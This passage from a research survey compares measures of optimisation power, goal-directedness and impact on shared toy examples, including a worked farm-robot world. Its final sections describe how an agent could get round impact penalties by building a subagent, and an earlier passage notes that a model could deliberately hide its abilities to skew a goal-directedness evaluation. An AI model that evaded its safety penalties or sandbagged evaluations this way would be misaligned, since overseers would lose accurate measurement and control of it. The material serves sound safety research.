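| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Guaranteed 3 | 3 | 0.58 bits | 0.17 | 0.14 bits |
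| Even gamble on 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 bits | −0.08 | −0.02 bits |
| Guaranteed 4 | 4 | 1.58 bits | 0.42 | Infinite |

The score is infinite because of the order of the two distributions in the formula. The divergence is infinite whenever $p'$ rules out an outcome that $p$ allows, and any $p'$ as good as a guaranteed 4 must itself be a guarantee, which rules out every other outcome. Swapping the two distributions would reduce the score to 1.58 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's. Garrabrant's measure allows other definitions of disturbance, and the choice can change the score.

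If we give up convex-linearity, individual outcomes no longer have scores. An agent that tosses a coin between the guaranteed 4 and the default gets a finite score, although the average of the two options' scores is infinite. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether we want to score the actual outcome or the probabilities the agent brought about.

Garrabrant's measure also resembles the impact measures, since both start from the distance between a baseline and what the agent brought about. An impact penalty counts the whole distance, while Garrabrant's measure counts only the part that the agent's goal required.

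### Random programs as the default

The default can also be a distribution over behaviour instead of outcomes. Yudkowsky suggested scoring a plan by how unlikely it is that a plan drawn at random from all possible plans would have at least as high an expected utility. This requires a probability for each plan. The simplest choice is to make all plans equally likely, but then almost any sensible behaviour scores as extremely improbable.

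Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence gives more weight to simpler behaviour. It uses a universal prior, in which a program that takes $C$ bits to specify has a weight of about $2^{-C}$, roughly the chance of producing it by typing bits at random. In outline, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,\zeta}\Big[\min_{\pi'} C(\pi') - C(U) - D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)\Big]$$

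Here $U$ is a goal, $\zeta$ is a set of beliefs about the world, and $\pi'$ ranges over the policies that do at least as well as $\pi$ by that goal and those beliefs. The last term is the distance of the beliefs from the universal prior $\zeta_0$. If we fix the goal and beliefs, the score is essentially Yudkowsky's, with the policy as the outcome and the universal prior as the default.

The subtractions deal with a problem that affects every attempt to find goals in behaviour. Any behaviour is perfect for some goal, because a goal can reward exactly that behaviour. Suppose a robot repeats a fixed list of random moves that takes 1,000 bits to write down. The goal "make these moves" also takes about 1,000 bits, so the robot scores about 0. Suppose instead that a chess program plays so well that any program matching it takes at least 1,000 bits. The goal of winning takes 200 bits and the beliefs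 take 50, so the chess program scores at least 750.

In one version, $C$ includes running time and memory as well as program length. Otherwise, a short program that searches every plan and takes the best would play well at anything the agent could model. The score also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant that doesn't grow with the policy's complexity. That constant matters little in a proof, but it could easily exceed a simple agent's score.

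Kosoy's measure is also very hard to compute because, as Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, it involves a maximum over all utility functions. They propose a ratio instead. The numerator is the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, fixed policies, so a policy with a numerator of 1 in 1,000 has a ratio of about 1,000.

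Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. This makes comparison with random behaviour difficult when the policies are highly coherent, because the classifier can separate them from random ones almost perfectly and its estimates bunch together at the top of the scale. Random behaviour is therefore a good default for distinguishing a purposeful agent from noise, but not for distinguishing between two purposeful agents. To address this, Xu and Rivera suggest a chain of baselines. For example, they would compare policies that are good for a few sparse rewards with policies that are good for rewards everywhere, and compare only the latter with random policies.

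### A mouse, some cheese and a coin toss

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row and sees cheese to its left or right. It can move either way. For each level of success the mouse could have, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves that level. They then take whichever of these models best predicts the mouse, and subtract the accuracy of predicting that every move is equally likely:

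$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{me}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\log \pi^{me}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the agent can base it on, $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options, and $\pi^{me}$ is one of the maximally random models. The paper uses natural logarithms, so its scores are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69. The table converts the scores to bits and adds Yudkowsky's measure, with an even chance of cheese as the default.

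| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Never | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when the agent does worse than chance. The unsigned version has an advantage for safety, because we would not want to overlook a system that reliably does the opposite of what we want.

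If we don't know the goal, we can take the maximum over a family of possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, a goal in the top right corner, and wind that pushes the agent towards the cliff 30% of the time. They lengthened the goal region from one square to four and measured an optimal policy for each length.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best goal found |
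|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 nats | 34.3 nats |
| 2 | 21.4 nats | 32.1 nats |
| 3 | 16.8 nats | 33.6 nats |
| 4 | 18.9 nats | 35.4 nats |

The score for the actual reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of purpose. With a goal of several squares, the agent still heads for the nearest ones. A narrower goal that rewards only those squares therefore predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does, which keeps the last column high. The values in that column are lower bounds, because the search for a goal can get stuck. This is why the best goal found in the first row scores below the actual reward, when it should score at least as high.

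They also made a policy increasingly random. When one action in ten was random, the score was 2.4 nats for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best goal found. When half of the actions were random, these fell to 0.20 and 2.9. The actual reward probably scores low even when one action in ten is random because the model assigns a low probability to serious mistakes, while a random action is as likely to take the agent off a cliff as on a harmless detour.

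MEG depends on which variables the modeller includes. Any system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score when measured against its own actions, so measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. If the modeller leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the system has no goal.

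### Language models between random and full effort

A low score against random behaviour can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a second reference point:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

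$R_\pi$ is the model's performance, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the performance of random choices, and $R_{\pi^*_c}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use of capability scores 1. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two average 17.5 cm. Suppose that a model's measurements, when measuring is its only job, are good enough for an average of 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. Measured against perfect performance, it would score only 0.6,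 and part of the shortfall would reflect poor measuring instead of low effort.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the top of the scale by testing each model on the parts of a task separately, then simulating 10,000 attempts that combined those abilities. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks, were gathering information, dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, building those towers despite disruptions, and a combination of all three. Each model had 30 runs at each task and subtask. In the building task, the environment replaced 20% of actions with random ones and added a distracting passage from Wikipedia 20% of the time.

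Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, falling slightly short on the information and combined tasks, but within the margin of error. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them.

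The scores differed from performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when that was their only task, but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked similarly across tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the information task when told to "really go for it", but still fell well short of what it could do.

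These models are old now, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The method is still useful, but it relies on models making a full effort on the small tasks. A model would score 1 if it made the same partial effort on the small tasks and the whole task, or if it deliberately hid its ability on the small tasks. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep answers short may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity instead.

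### Whose description of the situation?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer divides up the world. In one of its variations on the mouse example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour does exactly as well as trying to reach the black hole.

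An MEG score depends on how the modeller describes the environment. Suppose the mouse always goes left. If the modeller records only whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the mouse's decisions have no effect on the outcome and it scores 0. If the modeller also records which side it entered from, the goal "enter from the left" predicts every move, and the same mouse scores 1 bit.

Real goals create the same difficulty. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that it can be hard to tell which by watching the mouse, and that defining each goal precisely may be impractical outside toy examples. They also object that MEG treats everything except the agent as fixed or random, which fails when two mice compete and each responds to what it expects the other to do.

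*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. The frame includes a boundary around the agent, a set of causal variables, a rule for which goals are meaningful, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, unless a rule excludes that goal. The paper's argument is philosophical and leaves a formal proof to later work.

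The scores can still be useful. If two people agree on the outcomes, the goal and the default, they will calculate the same number, and they can use it to see whether a new version of a model pursues its instructions more persistently than the last. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. But we can't compare a score of 5 bits measured against random chess moves with a score of 5 bits measured against a club player, or treat either as a property of the player alone.

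### Why a high score doesn't mean danger

Optimisation power increases as the target becomes less probable, and improbable targets are often harmless. Yudkowsky writes that rearranging the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Writing such a play therefore scores well over 40 bits. He also imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position by default, an agent that wants the world destroyed scores 1 bit for setting the switch to destroy it.

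A system can also do great damage while scoring close to 0. Suppose an agent has an almost impossible goal, such as carving a sonnet on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy, and uses up every resource on Earth without getting any closer to it. By the agent's own ranking, the result is no better than what would have happened anyway, so it has almost no optimisation power. The people whose resources it used would rank the result very differently, but the calculation uses only the agent's preferences.

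The scores are still relevant to safety. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI that uses unethical or unsafe means to pursue a longer-term goal. A model that gives up easily is less likely to work around a safeguard than one that uses everything it can. But the same persistence makes a model better at finding a cure or fixing a bug, and a score relative to random behaviour is equally high in either case. To judge the danger, we also need to know what the agent's goal is and what it would do to other people to reach it.

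## Do the measures agree about the same small world?

Work on impact, POWER, empowerment and optimisation power mostly uses different example worlds, so the scores are hard to compare. The world below was invented so that all four kinds of measure can score the same three actions.

A robot on a farm starts in state $s_0$ and takes one action per step. If it waits, it moves into a yard ($W$), and on the next step it settles in one of two corners, $w_1$ or $w_2$. If it cuts its own power cable, it runs on a battery for one step ($C$) and then shuts down ($c_1$). If it opens a gate, it enters a lane ($G$) and then settles in one of four fields, $g_1$ to $g_4$. The world has 11 states, including seven final states that the robot never leaves, and the robot can never return to an earlier state. A passive robot, which takes the null action on every step, waits and then settles in $w_1$.

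### Three actions, ten scores

The table scores the robot's situation one step after each action, except in the optimisation power rows, which score a robot that reaches its favourite ending. That ending is $w_1$ after waiting, $c_1$ after cutting and $g_1$ after opening the gate. The last three columns treat the four fields as one outcome, "in a field", which leaves eight states.

| Measure and baseline | Wait | Cut | Gate | Wait (fields merged) | Cut (fields merged) | Gate (fields merged) |
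|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, starting state | 8/11 | 9/11 | 6/11 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| Relative reachability, inaction, losses only | 0 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Relative reachability, inaction, losses and gains | 0 | 5/11 | 8/11 | 0 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Attainable utility, inaction, losses and gains | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
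| Probability that the action is optimal, $\gamma$ near 1 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Optimisation power, all endings equally likely | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Optimisation power, random actions | 2.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Optimisation power, passive robot | 0 bits | infinite | infinite | 0 bits | infinite | infinite |

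Without discounting, relative reachability is the share of the world's states that the robot could reach from the baseline but can't reach now. From $s_0$ it could reach all 11, counting $s_0$ itself. From the yard it can reach three ($W$, $w_1$ and $w_2$), so it loses eight by waiting. From $C$ it can reach two, and from $G$ five. The inaction baseline compares the robot with a passive one, which would be in the yard after one step. Against that baseline, cutting the cable and opening the gate each lose the three states reachable from the yard. On the first step, the stepwise inaction baseline is also the yard, so without rollouts it gives the same figures.

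POWER is the average reward at the best ending still available. The highest of $n$ independent uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, which gives 2/3 for two corners, 1/2 for one shutdown and 4/5 for four fields. The discount factor doesn't change these figures, because the robot reaches its ending on the next step and stays there.

The probability that an action is optimal does depend on the discount factor. When the discount factor is near 1, only the endings matter, and each of the seven is equally likely to be the best. When it is near 0, only the reward on the robot's next step matters, so each action is optimal with probability 1/3. Turner and colleagues note the same dependence in their own example.

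Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of endings the robot can still choose between. Optimisation power uses a robot that acts at random as its baseline. That robot opens the gate a third of the time and then picks $g_1$ a quarter of the time, so the default probability of $g_1$ is 1/12 and the optimisation power of reaching it is $\log_2 12 = 3.58$.

### Changing only the baseline

Opening the gate has the lowest impact of the three actions under the starting-state baseline, while waiting has the lowest under the inaction baseline. The robot, the farm and the deviation measure are the same in both cases, so the baseline causes the difference.

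An agent that minimised the starting-state penalty would open the gate, which is the most power-seeking action according to POWER. Both measures are applied to the same facts, but the starting-state penalty counts options the robot has lost, while POWER counts options it still has.

With attainable utility, the two become the same calculation. Suppose the auxiliary goals are independent uniform rewards and we score each by its long-run average. At $s_0$, the robot can expect the best of seven draws, or 7/8. The average penalty is then

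$$\frac{7}{8} - \text{POWER}(\text{state after the action})$$

which is 0.21 for waiting, 0.38 for cutting and 0.08 for the gate. Minimising this penalty is the same as maximising POWER. The equality relies on the robot being able to reach every ending from the starting state, so that each action can only lose options. With the inaction baseline it fails, because the passive robot has already given up the fields and opening the gate counts as a gain.

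Cutting the cable goes from having the lowest POWER to the highest when the goal distribution favours shutdown. If 60% of goals reward only being shut down, and the rest each reward one of the other six endings in equal shares, POWER is 0.13 after waiting, 0.60 after cutting the cable and 0.27 after opening the gate.

A robot that wants to shut down and one that wants to sit in corner $w_1$ each make two moves whatever the default, but the default changes how much optimisation power they score for succeeding. If all endings are equally likely by default, both score 2.81 bits. If the default is random actions, the corner scores higher, because a third of random robots shut down by cutting the cable but only a sixth end up in that corner. If the default is a passive robot, the corner scores 0 and the shutdown scores infinity, because a passive robot would never shut down.

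*Optimisation Measures* (2023), the follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, describes the default as the state of affairs before the agent optimises, or in a counterfactual world where it doesn't. On the farm, the state before is $s_0$, which isn't an ending, so the first definition gives no score until somebody specifies how the robot would have carried on. Under the second, a robot that doesn't optimise could act at random or do nothing.

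Even a random baseline depends on what is picked at random. The robot has seven possible endings but 24 fixed policies, because a full policy specifies one of three first actions, one of two corners and one of four fields, even for places the robot never visits. Only two of the 24 policies lead to $g_1$, so picking a policy at random gives 3.58 bits, the same as picking actions at random. Picking an ending at random gives 2.81 bits.

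The infinite scores are fragile too. If a passive robot had a one in a thousand chance of rolling through the gate and into $g_1$, reaching $g_1$ would score about 10 bits. If the chance were one in a million, it would score about 20. Watching the farm for a week wouldn't reveal the difference, so a default of doing nothing can make the score depend mostly on a guess about rare accidents.

### Changing only the deviation measure

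Even with the inaction baseline held fixed, the comparison between actions depends on the formula for distance from it. If relative reachability counts only losses, cutting the cable and opening the gate both score 3/11. If it also counts gains, opening the gate has the larger impact, because it gives the robot access to five states that the passive robot couldn't reach, while cutting the cable gives it only two.

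Attainable utility reverses this result. With the same baseline and the same rule of counting losses and gains, cutting the cable scores 0.33 and opening the gate scores 0.25. To see why, let $X$ be the best reward in the yard and $Y$ the best reward in the fields. The difference between them is always

$$|X - Y| = 2\max(X, Y) - X - Y$$

The larger of $X$ and $Y$ is the best of six draws, which averages 6/7. The average difference is therefore $12/7 - 2/3 - 4/5$, or about 0.25. The same calculation for shutdown gives $3/2 - 2/3 - 1/2 = 1/3$.

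Relative reachability counts every newly reachable state in full, so a fifth new state adds as much as the first. Attainable utility measures how much better or worse the robot could do at a typical goal. A robot with four fields does only slightly better on average than one with two corners, while a robot that has shut down does much worse than either. Counting only losses widens the gap, to 0.25 for cutting and 0.06 for the gate.

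So two designers can agree to compare against a passive robot and to count gains, and still disagree about whether the gate or the power cable is the bigger disturbance. Unreachability would not settle the dispute, because the robot can't get back to the yard after either action, so both actions score 1.

With the starting-state baseline, the rule about gains makes no difference. The robot could reach everything from $s_0$, so no action can give it anything new.

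### Counting the fields as one

Suppose the modeller decides that it doesn't matter which field the robot is in. The farm itself doesn't change, but the gate's POWER falls from the highest of the three to a tie for the lowest, and its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. The probability that opening the gate is optimal drops from 4/7 to 1/4. The probability that waiting is optimal rises from 2/7 to 1/2, even though the description of the yard is the same.

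The coarser model also changes the impact scores. With the starting-state baseline, the gate moves from having the lowest impact to tying with cutting the cable for the highest. With the inaction baseline and losses only, both actions rise from 3/11 to 3/8, because the robot still loses the same three states but there are fewer states to divide by. If a designer set the penalty weight, $\beta$, on the detailed model, the same weight would give a 37.5% larger penalty on the coarser one.

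We can get most of these results without merging anything. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states in relative reachability, since people care about some states more than others. If each field has a weight of 1/4 and every other state a weight of 1, the scores exactly match the merged ones. For POWER, we can use only goals that give the four fields the same reward. For the version of optimisation power that treats all endings as equally likely, we can instead give each field a default probability of 1/16 and each of the other three endings 1/4.

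Merging outcomes is therefore another way to change the baseline for POWER and for this version of optimisation power. For relative reachability, it amounts to changing the deviation measure. Empowerment has no weights to adjust, so it falls from 2 bits to 0 only if the sensor can't distinguish the fields.

Some baselines are less sensitive than others to how we describe the outcomes. If a robot's goal is to reach any field and the baseline counts endings, reaching one scores $\log_2(7/4) = 0.81$ bits when the fields are separate outcomes and 2 bits when they are merged. If the baseline is random actions, it scores 1.58 bits either way, because a third of robots acting at random open the gate, however we divide up the places beyond it. Redrawing the outcomes changes the probabilities in a baseline that comes from counting, but not in one that comes from a process in the world.

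POWER and empowerment rank the three actions in the same order in both versions of the farm, because here both depend only on how many endings remain. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, in a world with a finite list of states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent there can adapt to a reward function it doesn't yet know. This holds if the distribution of rewards is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction in the space of possible rewards. They measure influence over the state at a random later time instead of after a fixed number of steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this measure gives the same order, with 0.9 bits after waiting, 0 after cutting and 1.8 after opening the gate.

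They also prove that an empowered state may offer no ability to adapt if the distribution over goals isn't isotropic. One example is a distribution in which every goal rewards the four fields equally. If the model still lists the fields separately, the robot in the lane has 2 bits of empowerment, more than in the yard. But its POWER is 1/2, less than in the yard, because choosing between fields is worth nothing to it. Whether the two measures agree therefore depends on the goal distribution, which isn't used to calculate empowerment.

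### From a farm to a realistic world

The numbers of corners and fields could have been different. With four corners and two fields, waiting would have the highest POWER and empowerment, and the starting-state penalty would favour it too. One constructed world can prove that a reversal is possible, but not how often reversals happen or how large they tend to be. Estimating their frequency and size well would require many worlds that resemble real deployments, and someone would have to decide which worlds are similar enough.

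The farm is also unusually easy to describe, because all 11 of its states can be listed, the result of every action is certain, and nobody else acts. *Measuring Optimization Power* accepts that exact scores cannot be calculated for the vast majority of real problems. For larger worlds, Krakovna and colleagues suggest calculating relative reachability over a set of representative states. A designer would then have to choose between the two halves of the table. Picking one field to represent all four would give the merged scores, perhaps without the designer noticing the choice.

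The symmetry is artificial too. Any two fields are an exact copy of the two corners, the kind of match the power-seeking theorems require. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness makes such matches hard to find, and they leave sets of options that are only nearly alike to future work. If one field flooded one year in ten and another flooded one year in twelve, an exact copy might no longer exist, even though the robot's position would hardly have changed.

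Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, such as a real field, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still give an agent almost no ability to adapt to a reward that varies continuously. For example, a robot that can stop at any of 1,000 distinguishable spots on a small patch of grass has about 10 bits of empowerment, but if the grass is much the same everywhere, the best spot is barely better than the worst.

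The farm model also ends after two moves, when all seven endings have 0 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 1/2. Both measures therefore give a robot standing in a field the same score as one with a severed cable. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death, and by that standard every robot on the farm is dead by the second step. A longer model would restore the difference, since a working robot in a field could go on to do other things. How much power the gate appears to give therefore depends partly on where the modeller ended the model.

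## What happens to a baseline when the agent can build another agent?

On the farm, only one robot acts, so what it could do and what could happen because of it are the same. The two differ once the robot can build a subagent, a second agent that acts for it. Armstrong worked out the consequences for impact measures in a series of posts, which he combined in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

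His example is a grid with two buttons. Robot A earns its task reward when any robot steps on the blue button. The red button defines the penalty, which is attainable utility preservation (AUP) with a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 the first time any robot steps on red. A starts eight steps from the red button, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the value of that goal is

$$V^A_R(s_0) = \gamma^8 \approx 0.43$$

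The superscript marks whose policy the formula optimises. With only one agent in the world, we could leave it out.

A can reach the blue button through a nine-step corridor that passes right next to the red button, or by a 28-step route that never brings A closer than eight steps to red. Under the inaction baseline, A stays at the start in the comparison world, where the value of the red button is 0.43. In the corridor, A would at one point be a single step from red, which raises that value to 0.9 and gives a penalty of 0.47 for that step alone. If the penalty weight is high, A takes the long route, even though this reduces the value of the blue button from 0.39 to 0.05.

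Now suppose a subagent, SA, walks down the corridor while A stays at the start. When SA is next to the red button,

$$V^{SA}_R = \gamma = 0.9 \qquad \text{but} \qquad V^A_R = \gamma^8 \approx 0.43$$

The penalty is zero because it uses the second number, which depends on what would happen if A stopped what it was doing and headed for the red button. A is still eight steps away. Armstrong calls measures like this indexical because they refer to one particular agent, much as the word "I" refers to a particular speaker.

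This works only if SA doesn't obey A. If A could send SA onto the red button by shouting, $V^A_R$ would be 0.9 and the penalty would return. The formula therefore counts any ability A can use, including another robot's ability to move. In another of Armstrong's layouts, A starts 15 steps from the red button (a value of 0.21) and can make SA mobile only by giving up its own legs. A can keep that value if SA obeys it and stays close enough to the button, but the value drops to 0 if SA neither obeys A nor goes to the button.

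To repair the penalty by including $V^{SA}_R$, the designer would first have to specify what counts as a subagent and what else it could have done. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor would do the same job as a simple subagent, and it makes no sense to ask how well the boulder could do if it decided to turn towards the red button, since it can't turn, and neither can a robot with a fixed program.

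### What each baseline still counts

Suppose SA is running and takes no orders, and A does nothing from then on. The stepwise inaction baseline then compares the world with an identical one, including whatever SA has just done. Every deviation measure gives zero for identical states, so *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that this baseline fails for every measure. If events are random, some penalty can remain, but it partly reflects chance. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* presents the lack of a penalty for inaction as an advantage. That is reasonable when there is one agent, but here it also means that A isn't penalized for anything SA does.

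Inaction rollouts restore part of the comparison. When A switches SA on, the rollouts compare "switch it on, then do nothing" with "do nothing at all". Because A does nothing afterwards, this amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when SA is created. The penalty covers SA's predicted actions once, in advance. However, the rollout has to use the policy A will actually follow, because SA may behave differently under another policy.

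With the full inaction baseline, A never builds SA in the comparison world, so the effects of SA's actions count for as long as they last.

The table gives A's penalty in two situations, counting both losses and gains. It assumes that A stays eight steps from the red button, that the button works only once, that building SA doesn't itself change A's options, and that the rollout covers a single step after any press.

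| What the measure tracks | Baseline | SA is next to the red button but won't press it | SA has pressed the red button |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A could do | Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 |
| What A could do | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 | 0.43, once, at creation |
| What A could do | Inaction | 0 | 0.43 per step |
| Whether red has been pressed | Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Whether red has been pressed | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 0 | 1, once, at creation |
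| Whether red has been pressed | Inaction | 0 | 1 per step |
| What A and SA could do together | Inaction | 0.47 per step | 0.43 per step |

Only the last row reflects whether a robot is one step from the button, and a designer can't calculate that row without identifying SA. With the inaction baseline, AUP limits A's ability to press red, but it limits only what SA actually does. In the first version of Armstrong's example, a robot could also gain the ability to teleport. The penalty stopped A from gaining this ability, but it didn't stop SA.

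### Is the baseline or the deviation measure at fault?

Krakovna suspected that the stepwise baseline contributed to the problem and asked whether deviation measures based on an agent's options did too. She predicted that attainable utility would be safe with the inaction baseline, and that measures of the state of the world would fail with the stepwise baseline. Armstrong's results confirm the second prediction and half of the first.

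Let $V^{A,SA}_R$ be the value if both robots did their best to get the red button pressed. The pair can always do at least as well as A can when SA's program is fixed:

$$V^{A,SA}_R \ge V^A_R$$

A penalty for losses limits how far $V^A_R$ can fall below its value in the comparison world, and the pair's value can't fall any further than that. A penalty for gains limits how far $V^A_R$ can rise, but the pair's value can be much higher than $V^A_R$, as it is in the corridor (0.9 against 0.43).

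With the inaction baseline, relative reachability therefore still works in its usual form, which penalizes only losses, while AUP still limits the agent's losses of power but no longer limits its gains. Armstrong thinks this is worse for AUP, which was meant to limit the agent's power. Naiff and Goel accept the result in their review but don't consider relative reachability safe either, because a powerful enough agent can do a lot of damage while keeping its own options open. They also point out that an agent could persuade a person to do the work instead of building another agent.

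To answer Krakovna's question, both the baseline and the deviation measure are at fault. The stepwise baseline stops counting what SA does, whichever deviation measure we use. Changing the baseline doesn't fix the other fault, which is that a measure of A's options leaves out gains in ability that A can't use. Armstrong sees this second fault as another case of an agent restricting itself to reduce its penalty, like the robot that would accept a loss to give up moving south.

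### A penalty paid once

Krakovna's main reply was that creating a subagent is itself penalised. She saw little point in discussing the stepwise baseline without rollouts, since it misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. With rollouts, A is penalised for creating SA if SA goes on to achieve an auxiliary goal. This penalty did not show up in Armstrong's original example because only A's own press of the red button counted and SA never went there. (In the later illustrated version, any robot's press counts.) She suggested choosing auxiliary goals so that any subagent would achieve at least one of them, such as reaching any state other than the one before SA existed.

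Armstrong, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspected was impossible. He also argued that penalizing the creation of SA isn't enough, because the penalty has to be larger than the one for A's other ways of doing the task, and there are no further penalties once SA exists. Doing nothing forever would incur an even smaller penalty, but designers want the agent to do something and will set the penalty weight accordingly.

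On the first point, Krakovna answered that the designer needs to identify only the starting state, not the subagent. That is true in the button world, where nothing changes unless A acts. In a world that changes by itself, the comparison world also leaves the starting state, so her example goal is achieved in both worlds and can no longer be used to detect that A has built anything.

Krakovna accepted the second point and suggested why it might happen. On the winding road, the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise the agent every time it steers away from a crash. Suppose the road has ten bends and getting safely round each one counts as a deviation of 1. A car that steers itself has a total penalty of 10. If its computer instead starts a second driving program before the first bend and then does nothing, the penalty is 1, even though the car follows the same path. She regarded the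 repeated penalty as a fault in inaction rollouts that needed fixing anyway. Fixing it would remove the advantage of delegating in this case, but delegating could still lower the penalty in other tasks.

Krakovna wrote under *(In)action rollouts* that Armstrong still hadn't dealt with subagents that achieve an auxiliary goal. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends almost entirely on what would happen if A pursued the auxiliary goals, which it never does, and agreed that the argument needed examples. The examples in the illustrated post partly support both Krakovna and Armstrong. If the rollouts use the null action, SA is never completely free. But in one layout with the inaction baseline, A would accumulate penalties on either route to the blue button and none if it stayed put and let SA go.

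That layout has one auxiliary goal. Armstrong concedes that a large set of goals would impose many more constraints, but argues that an intelligent subagent could satisfy more of them than a simple machine. Neither he nor Krakovna measured how often building a subagent would be the easiest option in a realistic world, so the size of the problem remained unknown.

Turner then tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task reward, which meant the agent could no longer get better at its task without changing its measured ability. Armstrong answered that the penalty still vanishes whenever the agent does nothing. Turner accepted this as an open problem but expected a better design to solve it. Krakovna objected that a penalty based only on the task reward would ignore side effects that didn't affect that reward.

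In the AXRP interview a year later, Krakovna thought option-based deviation measures were more likely to last than any existing baseline. If she is right, a better baseline could ensure that a subagent's actions count, but the deviation measure would still miss abilities that the first agent can't use.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) makes a more hopeful case for penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility. It predicts that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, these penalties will encourage the agent to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect. This fits the result for losses, since an obedient subagent helps preserve $V^A_R$. But this is a prediction, and people may not be able to stop a subagent even if the agent that built it can.

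### Measuring the world, whoever acts

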